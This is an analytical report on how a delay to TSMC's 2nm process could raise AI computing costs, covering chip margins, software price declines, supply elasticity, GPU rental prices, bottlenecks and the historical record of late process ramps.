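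Nvidia may not be passing on the full increase in memory prices. In November 2025 it expected to hold its margin in the mid-70s despite rising input costs, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). A year later it forecast a margin of 71 to 72% for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that margin, production costs would take 28 to 29 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 25. A change in the mix of products could also explain the lower margin.

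The table of price rises assumes that prices follow costs. But a seller with a 75% margin can charge as much as buyers will pay, so a delay to a new process might raise prices by making chips scarce, even if it hardly changed the cost of making each chip.

### Why a small share of the bill can still matter

The pass-through calculation works when wafers become more expensive. A delayed process instead leaves the designer with a slower die, and the die's speed affects the value of everything around it.

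Logic dies make up only 14% of an accelerator's production cost, but they do all of its arithmetic. A die on N2 does about 26 to 32% more work than one of the same area on N3E. If the memory, the packaging and the $35,000 price stay the same, a buyer who has to take the older die pays 26 to 32% more for each calculation. Making up the difference with more chips would cost $9,100 to $11,200 per accelerator, about ten times what the dies cost. The extra chips would also need servers, network connections and floor space.

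This reply can be weaker for inference, because the chip often has to wait for data. If a chip spends 70% of its time waiting for memory, making the logic 30% faster shortens only the remaining 30%, and the chip's output rises by 7%. Nvidia would also probably charge more for a faster chip, so buyers would lose less than the full 26 to 32% if it were delayed.

For a buyer who would otherwise have received N2 chips, losing this one process step raises the cost of computing by between a few per cent and about 30%. The increase is towards the top of that range for training large models and towards the bottom for memory-bound inference. The sceptics' estimate of 0.5% is much too low, and the shift formula's estimate of 37 to 49% for a year's delay is too high unless other improvements stop as well.

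Memory may soon depend on logic processes too. SK hynix already uses an advanced TSMC logic process for the base die, the bottom layer of an HBM4 stack. 권 quotes a securities analyst who thinks HBM5 is likely to need 2nm or finer, but HBM5 will come too late to affect costs in 2027.

### Hopper to Blackwell on the same process family

A delay also matters less if designers can improve chips on the process they already have, as Nvidia did between Hopper and Blackwell. It made the H100 on TSMC's 4N process and the Blackwell chips on 4NP, both refinements of TSMC's 5nm generation. Yet Epoch AI rates the GB200 at 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB300 at 2.33 times.

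Most of the first gain came from using more silicon. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and each GPU in a GB200 at about 5 × 10¹⁵, 2.5 times as fast. The Blackwell GPU has two large logic dies to the H100's one, which accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 1.25 came from better circuit design, the refined process and a higher power limit. Epoch's ratings imply that the price rose only about 1.4-fold, and 2.5 divided by 1.4 is roughly the 1.76.

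A second logic die costs about $450, so Nvidia could double the silicon without coming close to doubling the price. Memory and packaging added more to the cost. Epoch estimates that the H200, a Hopper chip with extra memory, costs $3,480 to produce, a little over half as much as the B200.

The GB300 is 50% faster than the GB200 on 4-bit numbers but no faster on 8-bit ones. Epoch scores each chip on its best number format, so the GB300's rating of 2.33 overstates the gain for buyers whose work needs 8 bits. For them, the rating drops to about 1.55, below the GB200's. A buyer who can switch from 8 bits on an H100 to 4 bits on a GB300 gets about 4.7 times as many operations per dollar. This is twice the 2.33 rating because Epoch counts a 4-bit operation as half of an 8-bit one.

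Peak arithmetic speed also leaves out gains from better memory. The H200 has the same logic as the H100 but 141 GB of faster memory instead of 80 GB. It answers many inference requests faster, but the two chips score the same on Epoch's measure.

In Epoch's series, Nvidia's best widely sold chip rose from 0.80 in the first quarter of 2023, when the H100 was new, to 1.72 in the last quarter of 2024, when the GB200 arrived. That is growth of 55% a year, above the long-run trend of 37% and slightly above the recent trend of 49%. A new chip generation can therefore keep up with the trend without a new process generation, which is strong evidence against assuming that a year's process delay sets everything back by a year.

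It is less clear that Nvidia could double the silicon again. Lithography machines can't print a logic die much larger than 800 mm² in one exposure, so a designer who wants more silicon has to join more dies in a bigger package. Joining two dies already required a new form of CoWoS, whose yields were poor at first. Power also rose, from 700 watts for an H100 to about 1,200 for each GPU in a GB200, so speed improved 2.5-fold but speed per watt only 1.5-fold. A company with spare electricity may not mind, but one whose data centre is already at its power limit would gain much less from another doubling of silicon made on an older process, so a late N2 would hurt it more.

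### The price of a fixed benchmark score

Most people who use AI pay for answers rather than chips, and the price of an answer of a given quality has fallen much faster than the price of computing.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this decline. They took the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. They then multiplied each price by the number of tokens a model needed to complete a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. This matters because a newer model can charge less per token and still cost more to use, if it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. With the cost of each test run in hand, they fitted this equation:

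log(cost) = a + b × score + c × time

The score is on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c is the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The main sample includes only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score, because cost-conscious buyers would have little reason to choose the others.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
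|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | too few models | too few models |

The paper puts the overall price decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. The open-weight column helps to separate the causes, because any provider can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. A faster fall among all models than among open-weight ones suggests that the owners of closed models were cutting their margins. On GPQA-Diamond, the 5.3-fold decline is the product of 3.2 from better algorithms, 1.43 from cheaper hardware and 1.15 from competition. On AIME, competition contributes a factor of about 2.5, more than hardware does.

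The hardware factor is based on a 30% annual fall in the cost of a given level of performance. That figure comes from an Epoch analysis whose title refers to performance per dollar improving by about 30%, which lowers costs by only 23%. Using 23% would raise the factor attributed to algorithms from 3.2 or 3.3 to about 3.5 or 3.6.

The choice of models raises a larger doubt. When models that did not improve on earlier ones are included, the price of open-weight performance on GPQA-Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval includes no decline. The rate also varies from 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores to 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues compare their threefold algorithmic gain with an energy-efficiency study that found a 3.1-fold gain on fixed hardware, but that study covered 2023 to 2025, so the gain was about 1.8-fold a year. Threefold a year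 is therefore a reasonable central figure for recent, capable models but probably too high for AI use as a whole. The price data also end in November 2025, before most of the rise in memory costs.

### What software does to a delay

These rates make it possible to express a hardware setback as time. The number of months that software needs to offset a given cost increase is:

months = 12 × log(cost ratio) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

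| Yearly fall in price | Months to offset a 1.5-fold cost | Months to offset a 1.8-fold cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 5-fold | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 3-fold | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 1.7-fold | 9.2 | 13.3 |

The shift formula implies that a 12-month delay would raise hardware costs about 1.5-fold, an increase that two to three months of progress at the headline rates would cancel. But those rates include hardware gains that a delay would hold back. Removing these gains from the main sample, which combines open and closed models, leaves progress of 3.7-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 8.2-fold on AIME. At those rates, cancelling the increase would take two to four months.

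But the software gains would have come with or without a chip delay. Suppose a task costs $1.00 to run at the end of 2026, and everything except hardware lowers its price 3.7-fold in a year. If hardware also improves by 49%, the task costs 18 cents at the end of 2027. If hardware doesn't improve, it costs 27 cents. The price falls far below a dollar in both cases, but it is 49% higher without the hardware improvement.

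The delay would postpone the date when a task becomes affordable by a matter of months. If it stopped all hardware progress for a year, a fixed amount of work in December 2027 would cost 50% more than it would have without the delay.

The ratio would change only if the delay changed how fast software improves. Expensive chips give programmers more reason to use less computing, which would narrow the gap. But they also make experiments more expensive, and Gundlach and colleagues note that costly evaluations slow model improvement. That would widen the gap. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

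### Why training budgets respond differently

A fixed-capability price is the price of a constant level of model quality as the technology improves. But when a better algorithm lets companies training the most advanced models reach last year's quality with a third of the computing, they usually use the same amount of computing to train a better model, so their bills do not fall.

The same thing happens when people use those models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year while the price of any given score fell. In their example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times more.

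For these companies, a hardware delay directly affects the budget. The run of 10²⁶ operations that uses $59 million worth of chip lifetime would use about $89 million worth if hardware cost 1.5 times as much per operation. A company that couldn't spend more would have to cut the run by a third, to about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Better algorithms could make up for the smaller run, but the company had already been counting on them to improve the full-sized run.

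## The case that scarce capacity sets the price

In a shortage, an AI company may have to cut its training run even if it has the money, because nobody has chips to sell. When buyers want more accelerators than exist, the price rises until some of them drop out, and it settles at what the last available chip is worth to the buyer who gets it. On this third view, a delayed process makes computing more expensive by reducing the number of chips, even if the process would have improved each chip only slightly.

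### From missing chips to a higher price

How far the price rises depends on how much buyers cut their purchases in response. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e. At e = 1, a 1% price rise cuts the quantity buyers want by about 1%. At e = 0.5, it cuts that quantity by only about 0.5%, so the price has to rise further to clear the same shortage.

If e is the same at every price, the quantity demanded is proportional to price^(−e). Suppose a delay removes a fraction q of the supply. Buyers have to make do with 1 − q of the original quantity, and solving for the price gives:

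price ratio = (1 − q)^(−1/e)

A 10% loss therefore multiplies the price by 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 at e = 1 and by 1 ÷ 0.9² = 1.23 at e = 0.5.

| Supply lost | e = 2 | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

An elasticity of 1 describes buyers with fixed budgets, who spend the same total on fewer chips. At 0.5, buyers spend 11% more in total for 10% fewer chips, which fits AI companies that would rather raise more money than fall behind a rival. Over a year or more, buyers can also switch to smaller models, keep old chips running or postpone projects, all of which raises the elasticity. The range from 0.5 to 1 is a judgement. If supply fell by 20%, prices would rise by 25% at an elasticity of 1 and by 56% at 0.5.

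The loss q should be measured in computing power rather than packages, because a fast chip supplies more computing than a slow one. It is smaller in the rental market than in the market for new chips, because renters can use every chip in service, old or new. In Dean's forecast, chips made in 2027 supply 60% of the computing in use at the end of that year, so losing a tenth of their computing power would reduce the total by 6%. Rents would rise by 6% at e = 1 or 13% at e = 0.5, a little over half the rise in the price of new chips.

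### Why supply responds slowly

High prices normally encourage producers to make more, but a foundry needs years to increase output. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab (a chip factory) takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Construction alone takes longer than *GATE* assumes. A fab begun in December 2026 would start production between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029 and reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

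Almost all the logic dies that buyers can get by December 2027 will therefore come from fabs that are already built or nearly finished. Since an accelerator ships about ten weeks after its logic wafer is complete, the wafers have to be ready by about mid-October. If N2 ran into serious problems in early 2027, TSMC could not build extra 3nm lines in time to replace it.

Customers also could not easily switch to another manufacturer. Nenni, a semiconductor industry commentator, writes in *TSMC to Elon Musk* (2026) that TSMC's N3 process has no competition among foundries that make chips for other companies. He adds that moving a design from TSMC's N5 to N3 is much easier than moving it to Samsung's 3nm or 2nm process.

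In July 2026, TSMC raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, but much of this money will pay for wafers that arrive after 2027. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid to high single-digit percentage a year, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. Capacity for the leading processes grows faster because TSMC concentrates its additions there.

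### The shortage at 3nm

N3 is the process behind most of the newest accelerators, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350. Designers of phone chips, server processors, car chips and the base dies of HBM stacks want it too. TSMC does not usually add capacity to a process once the process reaches its planned size. In 2026 it made an exception for N3, and by October it had four fabs on the way, according to a Chinese transcript of its earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

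| New N3 fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan, first addition | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab on the site | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second addition | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab on the site | 2028 |

TSMC has moved its Arizona schedule slightly earlier since April, when it gave the date only as the second half of 2027. Even so, few accelerators sold in 2027 will contain a die made in Arizona. The first Tainan addition can contribute more, but if it takes one to two years to ramp up, it won't reach full output until 2028 or 2029.

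Meanwhile, TSMC is getting more N3 wafers from its existing factories by converting 5nm equipment to 3nm work, sharing capacity among its N7, N5 and N3 lines, and raising the output of each line. These measures have increased N3 output substantially. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, TSMC's revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion and N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 25% to 33%, which implies that N3 revenue grew by about 70%. Even if every N3 customer had paid the full 15% price increase that TrendForce reported for the second half of the year, N3 output would have grown by about half in six months.

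So supply isn't completely fixed in the short run, and a forecast that assumes it is would overstate a delay's effect. But each machine converted to N3 stops making 5nm-class wafers, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips need, and N5 revenue hardly grew over the same two quarters.

Demand rose at least as fast as capacity. On 15 October 2026, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Customers kept raising their requests while TSMC added capacity, so he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. On the same call, TSMC said it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박.

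Chipmakers have an incentive to describe demand as strong, and customers may ask for more than they need during a shortage. Wei acknowledged the second problem in July, saying that he believed each customer's figures but that "all the truth together is not a truth", presumably because rival customers were counting on winning the same business. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand, and it has sent staff to check the progress of American data centres and their power supply. After those checks, its estimate of demand still exceeded supply, which is better evidence of a shortage than the order book.

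### How phone chips could return to 3nm

Because of the shortage, N2 affects even AI chips that do not use it. In *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (2026), Liu reports that phone-chip designers are moving their flagship products to 2nm this year, partly for better specifications but mainly to avoid the heavily booked 3nm lines and secure more supply. Each design that leaves N3 frees wafers for other customers, including accelerator designers.

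If N2 were late, those phone chips would have to stay on N3. Phone makers launch new models every year and could not wait, so they would compete with AI companies for N3 wafers. The accelerators most affected would then be Rubin and others of its generation made on N3, even though they don't use 2nm.

TSMC's figures for the third quarter of 2026 allow a rough estimate of this effect. N2 brought in 8% of wafer revenue and N3 33%. At about $30,000 for an N2 wafer and $25,000 for an N3 wafer, TSMC sold roughly one N2 wafer for every five N3 wafers. Making the N2 chips on N3, which is less dense, would take about 15% more wafers, so demand for N3 would rise by about 23%. If TSMC had no spare capacity and cut every order in the same proportion, each customer would get 81% of what it wanted. That 19% shortfall would raise the price by 23% at e = 1 and by 52% at e = 0.5.

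N2 is already in production, so a setback now would mostly reduce TSMC's planned growth. The company expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, so a setback could remove at least as many wafers as in this example.

AI chips would probably lose less than 19%, because their designers can afford to pay more for a wafer than phone companies can. At the yields and prices used earlier, a wafer of B200 dies makes 19 accelerators, which leave Nvidia about $560,000 after it pays for memory, packaging and everything else in them. Phone companies would lose to Nvidia in an open auction because they couldn't match that amount. A wafer holds about 580 good phone chips of 1 cm², so each would have to be worth nearly $1,000, about the price of a whole flagship phone.

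TSMC doesn't auction its capacity. Wei said in April that it does not play favourites among its customers, and in July that it would not suddenly multiply its prices and squeeze customers out of the market. Its tone may be hardening. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said the company asserted its bargaining power more openly on its October call. The reported wafer price increases are still small compared with what the scarcest wafers are worth, so most of the profit from scarcity goes to the companies that buy the wafers and sell the finished chips.

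TSMC's revenue figures suggest that AI gets most of the extra output anyway. Its high-performance computing category, which covers accelerators, server processors and networking chips, accounted for about nine-tenths of revenue growth between the first and third quarters of 2026. Phone revenue rose by only about 5%.

By September, Liu reported in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (2026) that a shortage of 2nm capacity might also keep phone-chip designers divided between processes through 2027. If so, an on-time N2 would free fewer N3 wafers than its planned output suggests, so a delay would remove fewer from the expected supply.

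A delay to 18A could also increase demand for TSMC's wafers. Intel is a TSMC customer as well as a competitor, and it might order more from TSMC if it could not make enough processors in its own factories. Those processors would compete directly with accelerators, because TSMC is already dividing its scarce wafers among central processors, GPUs and custom AI chips, as Wei described in July.

### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

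Rents react to scarcity faster than purchase prices because many customers pay by the hour. In the first half of 2025, rents suggested that supply was ample. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that the Silicon Data index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. More than 300 providers had entered the market.

That changed in 2026. On the Ornn index, which the venture investor Tunguz follows, the rent of a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. The gap between the B200 and the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80, so the H200's rent also rose, by about 55%. A factory ramp is too slow to have caused a jump in six weeks. Tunguz links the jump to demand from new AI models, noting that every major release since September 2025 came before or during a rise in B200 rents. Major releases are frequent enough that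 some of this may be coincidence, but a surge in demand is the obvious explanation for such a sudden change.

Providers were still raising prices in the autumn. The cloud company Nebius increased its on-demand rates from 1 October 2026, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The table compares Nebius's rates with the implied rents for late November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

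| Chip | Nebius, before October | Nebius, from October | Rise | Implied rent, late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% | $6.88 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% | $9.52 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% | $10.85 |

The price levels are unreliable. In the last column an H200 costs 2.3 times as much as an H100, although the two have the same logic die and Nebius charges only 1.2 times as much. The H200 figure had also jumped 14.7% in a week, which suggests it was based on few transactions. Measures differ even for the widely traded H100. In mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A forecaster should therefore use one index and compare its changes over time.

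The H100 is still the most informative case. A four-year-old chip should get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. If its rental price had followed the trend in price-performance, which improves by 37 to 49% a year, it would have fallen from $2.36 in June 2025 to between $1.34 and $1.51 by late November 2026. The implied price of $2.95 is about twice that. The starting and finishing figures come from different indexes, but the price is still nearly twice what the trend would suggest if October's transaction price is used instead.

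Some of that gap reflects the higher cost of replacing an H100 now that memory is so expensive. The rest seems to come from scarcity, and is larger than any price rise in the supply-loss table. This supports the view that buyers' needs set the price when chips are short. It does not show which input is short, because a shortage of memory, packaging or powered data-centre space would raise the rent of an old chip just as a shortage of logic wafers would.

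### Whether wafers are the limit

Wafer supply probably did not limit AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the share of world silicon, memory and packaging supply used by the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It based this on the number of chips each had sold or stocked and the amount of each input per chip. The four companies used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of the logic wafers made on 3nm to 5nm processes, or about 400,000 of 3.2 to 3.5 million. Epoch concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

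An accelerator needs all its parts, so the scarcest one decides how many accelerators the industry can make:

accelerators = the smallest of (logic supply, HBM supply, packaging supply)

Suppose the industry has enough logic for 110 accelerators, HBM for 105 and packaging for 100, so it makes 100. If a delay removes 10% of the logic, enough remains for 99, and output falls by 1%. At e = 1, the price rises by about 1%, compared with 11% if logic had been the scarcest part. With a larger surplus of logic, the delay would not affect output.

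But phones, PCs and servers were using the other 88%. If the four designers' needs had doubled, they would have needed another 12% of the world's output, which is more than TSMC's capacity usually grows in a year. Epoch's figure also combines 3nm with 5nm, while the 2026 shortage is worst at 3nm, which both the new accelerators and the flagship phone chips use.

Packaging capacity has also grown much faster than a foundry can expand wafer production. According to the benchmarks Epoch AI uses, CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase. At that rate, the shortage was likely to shift from packaging to logic chips eventually.

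By 2026, the bottleneck had shifted at least partly to wafers. In January, TSMC's management said its own wafer supply, rather than electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. On the April call, a JPMorgan analyst said TSMC's customers were also naming wafers as their biggest constraint. In July, however, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was still so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed competing packaging from other companies because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

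The objection from 2025 is therefore only partly right. Logic no longer seems to have a comfortable surplus, but packaging and memory are still scarce enough that accelerator output would fall by less than the wafer supply. If packaging stayed the tightest input through 2027, the 19% loss calculated for N3 would overstate the fall in accelerator output. The size of any remaining logic surplus is uncertain because TSMC does not publish accelerators' share of N3 wafers.

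### Contracts and weaker demand

Long contracts protect many large buyers from a sudden price rise, but they don't increase the supply of chips. Suppose fixed-price contracts cover 70 of every 100 accelerators and a delay removes 10. If sellers honour every contract, buyers without contracts have 20 accelerators to share instead of 30. The price they pay rises by 50% at e = 1 and by 125% at e = 0.5. Averaged over all buyers, the price rises by 11% or 28%, at least as much as it would without contracts.

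Who pays more therefore depends mostly on contracts. At the end of 2027, a large AI company with chips on order might pay no more than before, while a university or start-up renting by the hour would pay far more. Some contract holders would resell their computing at the higher price, which would narrow the difference, and others would have to renew at the new price before the end of the year.

Demand may not stay this strong. Chip shares were falling sharply in Asia when TSMC held its October call. 박 attributes the fall to calls for slower AI development, doubts about returns on investment, and worries about financing as interest rates rose. TSMC replied that it had seen no sign of a slowdown and that its demand estimate already allowed for customers' finances. In July, Wei had expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he was not sure whether it would dip before then.

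A modest dip in demand would lower prices, but a delay would still raise them by the same percentage. If buyers wanted 10% fewer chips at every price and every chip still sold, the price at e = 1 would be 10% lower with or without the delay, and the delay would still multiply it by 1.11. The delay would have a smaller effect only if demand fell far enough to leave chips unsold, because the lost supply would then come first out of the surplus. H100 rents behaved much like this in 2024, when they kept falling even though Blackwell was late. Buyers in such a market would still have to wait for the better chip, but they would pay little or nothing extra for scarcity.

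## How often leading-edge ramps have slipped, and by how much

All three views start from a delay of 12 to 18 months, so a forecaster needs to know how often one happens. Of 17 leading-edge processes from TSMC's 40nm in 2008 to the first 3nm chips and Intel's 20A, three entered volume production at least a year late. Foundries cancelled two more before that stage. The late ones are 20% of the 15 completed ramps, or 29% of all 17 if cancellations count as delays. Most of these delays and cancellations were Intel's, and TSMC had at most one.

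### The record from 40nm to 3nm

The table's first date column shows the earliest promise that gave a date for volume production. For TSMC's 40nm, 7nm and 5nm, it shows the date promised for an earlier step (first wafers or risk production), and the slip is for that step. The slip runs from the end of the promised period, so a start on 31 December 2022 would still meet a promise of "second half of 2022". An asterisk marks a company's move to a new type of transistor.

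| Process | First promise | Volume production | First widely sold product | Slip in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 40nm | Q2 2008 (first wafers) | Q4 2008 | Graphics card, April 2009 | 0 |
| TSMC 28nm | Q1 2010 | October 2011 | Graphics card, January 2012 | 19 (or 3) |
| TSMC 20nm | 2013 | January 2014 | Phone, September 2014 | 1 |
| TSMC 16nm* | Q1 2015 | Q2 2015 | Phone, September 2015 | up to 3 |
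| TSMC 10nm | 2016 | Late 2016 or early 2017 | Tablet, June 2017 | up to 3 |
| TSMC 7nm | 2017 (risk production) | April 2018 | Phone, September 2018 | 0 |
| TSMC 5nm | 2019 (risk production) | April 2020 | Phone, October 2020 | 0 |
| TSMC N3 | Second half of 2022 | 29 December 2022 | Phone, September 2023 | 0 |
| Intel 22nm* | Second half of 2011 | Second half of 2011 | PC, April 2012 | 0 |
| Intel 14nm | End of 2013 | 2014 | PC, autumn 2014 | 3 or more |
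| Intel 10nm | Second half of 2016 | 2019 | Laptop, second half of 2019 | about 30 |
| Intel 7nm (Intel 4) | 2021 | September 2023 | Laptop, December 2023 | about 21 |
| Intel 20A* | 2024 | Cancelled, September 2024 | None | no end date |
| Samsung 7nm | 2018 | October 2018 | Phone, August 2019 | 0 |
| Samsung 5nm | 2020 | 2020 | Phone, around the end of 2020 | 0 |
| Samsung 3nm* | 2021 | June 2022 | Watch, 2024; phone, 2025 | 6 |
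| GlobalFoundries 7nm | Second half of 2018 | Abandoned, August 2018 | None | no end date |

TSMC has kept to some of its target dates for years. On the *Technology Leadership* page of its 2013 annual report, TSMC planned 10nm volume production for 2016 and 7nm risk production for 2017. The dates hardly moved after that. In the *Q2 2015 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2015), co-chief executive Mark Liu still expected to start 10nm production at the end of 2016 and to qualify 7nm in the first quarter of 2017. In its 2017 annual report, TSMC scheduled 5nm risk production for 2019, and it met that date.

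One likely reason is that TSMC avoids changing everything at once. Its 16nm process introduced the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around three sides of a raised silicon fin. But TSMC kept wiring similar to that of its 20nm process, on which it had already shipped more than half a million wafers, so its engineers could concentrate on the transistor. Liu described a similar plan for 7nm, which would reuse tools and experience from 10nm.

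Intel introduced FinFETs at 22nm on schedule in 2011, ahead of every other foundry. At 14nm it had trouble with defects, and in October 2013 it postponed the start of production from the end of that year to early 2014. Its 10nm process was later delayed too.

Intel's next process, first called 7nm and later Intel 4, was due in 2021. In July 2020, the company told investors that yields were about 12 months behind its target and that it had delayed its first 7nm processor by about six months, to late 2022 or early 2023. The processor reached shops in December 2023, up to a year after the revised date. Intel had also planned to make the main dies of a data-centre GPU on the process but bought them from TSMC instead.

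Intel planned to introduce nanosheet transistors and backside power with its 20A process in 2024. That September, it cancelled 20A before any customer had received a chip made on it. Intel moved the engineers to 18A and used outside foundries for the processors it had planned to make on 20A. It said good progress on 18A had allowed it to save money by dropping 20A.

GlobalFoundries, which made most of AMD's processors at the time, planned to ramp its 7nm process in the second half of 2018, but that August it stopped the work indefinitely for financial reasons. AMD moved its newest processors to TSMC, so buyers still received 7nm chips, though they had lost a competing supplier.

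A factory can also be late when its process is mature. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and promised production in 2024. In July 2023 it moved the date to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, but the fab met the original date by starting volume production in the last quarter of 2024. The second Arizona fab was first due in 2026. In April 2026 TSMC scheduled its volume production for the second half of 2027, and by October it had narrowed the date to the third quarter, up to nine months after the end of 2026.

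### Promises that moved

The 28nm row has two figures because TSMC changed which milestone its early-2010 date referred to. In September 2008, the company expected "initial production" in the first quarter of 2010 (TSMC 2008). Eleven months later, it described the process as still "on schedule", but the early-2010 date now referred to risk production (TSMC 2009). Risk production then slipped by a quarter, to the end of June 2010, according to CDRinfo's *TSMC Unveils Roadmap to 20nm Process*. Volume production did not begin until October 2011 (TSMC 2011).

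A customer who understood "initial production" as the first chips for sale waited 19 months longer than planned. If TSMC meant risk production, the slip was three months. The table lists the 19-month figure first because most customers can't sell risk wafers.

TSMC's target dates for 16nm moved in both directions. In October 2013, chairman Morris Chang expected volume production of 20nm in the first quarter of 2014 and of 16nm a year later, according to Electronics360's *TSMC Sees Fast Ramp for 20-nm* (2013). In January 2014, *TSMC 16nm to hit volume production this year* (Chester, 2014) reported a 16nm target of the end of that year. In October 2014, Wei said 16nm production would start at the end of the second quarter of 2015 or early in the third, which he described as pulling the schedule in (*Q3 FY2014 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2014).

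KitGuru's *TSMC postpones mass production of 16nm chips to Q2 2015* described the same announcement as a postponement from early 2015. Both descriptions can be right if TSMC had quietly adopted a later date in between. The slip is up to three months from the first promised date and up to six from the January target. According to DV Hardware, Liu later said TSMC had started 16nm a little late.

Almost every ramp would appear on time if measured against the latest promised date, because a company can move the date shortly before missing it. Using the first promised date avoids this but favours companies that commit later. Intel gave its 10nm date years in advance, while TSMC gave a date for the first wafers of its 40nm process only weeks before they were due.

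### Counting the late ramps

| Group | Completed ramps 12 or more months late | If cancelled processes count as late |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Intel | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Samsung | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GlobalFoundries | none completed | 1 of 1 |
| All | 3 of 15 (20%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| New transistor type | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Same transistor type | 3 of 12 | 4 of 13 |

If the 28nm promise referred to risk production, TSMC would have no late ramps, and the totals would fall to 2 of 15 and 4 of 17.

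Past start dates don't support the idea that introducing nanosheets will make 2nm-class processes harder to ramp. All three completed ramps with a new transistor type began within about six months of the promised date, while Intel's two long delays came on processes that kept the FinFET. The 28nm process is a borderline case because it introduced a new gate material for TSMC without changing the transistor's shape. If it counted as a new transistor type, one of four such ramps would have started more than about six months late. Start dates can also be misleading, since Samsung's 3nm process went into production long before its new transistors gave acceptable yields.

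The completed ramps in the table started either within about nine months of the promised date or at least 19 months after it. Three late cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a gap between short and long delays is plausible. Foundry engineers can fix an ordinary yield problem within a few quarters. If the process design itself is flawed, they may have to redo much of it and repeat the qualification. A forecaster who thinks a delay of more than a year is possible should therefore also consider a delay of two or three years.

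### Intel's 10nm

Intel's 10nm process was meant to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as its 14nm process. Intel's lithography machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which was too long to print the circuits' finest lines in one exposure. Machines using extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, were not ready, so Intel split single layers across several steps, a technique called multipatterning. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) reported that some features needed up to six exposures.

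Each added exposure can introduce misalignment or a defect. Suppose each exposure leaves 98% of dies undamaged. A chip with ten critical layers would have a yield of 82% with one exposure per layer (0.98¹⁰) and 30% with six (0.98⁶⁰). The extra steps also lengthen production, so engineers wait longer to learn whether a fix has worked.

Intel blamed multipatterning for its low 10nm yields and admitted, in remarks relayed by MacSurfer, that its scaling goal had been very ambitious. TOP500 suspected that new materials in the transistor contacts also contributed, though Intel had not disclosed enough to be sure. SemiAccurate's *Intel guts 10nm to get it out the door* (2018) put initial yields at 8 to 10%, compared with an expected 50 to 60% for a new process. Intel never confirmed those figures. If they were right, each working die used about six times as much silicon as planned.

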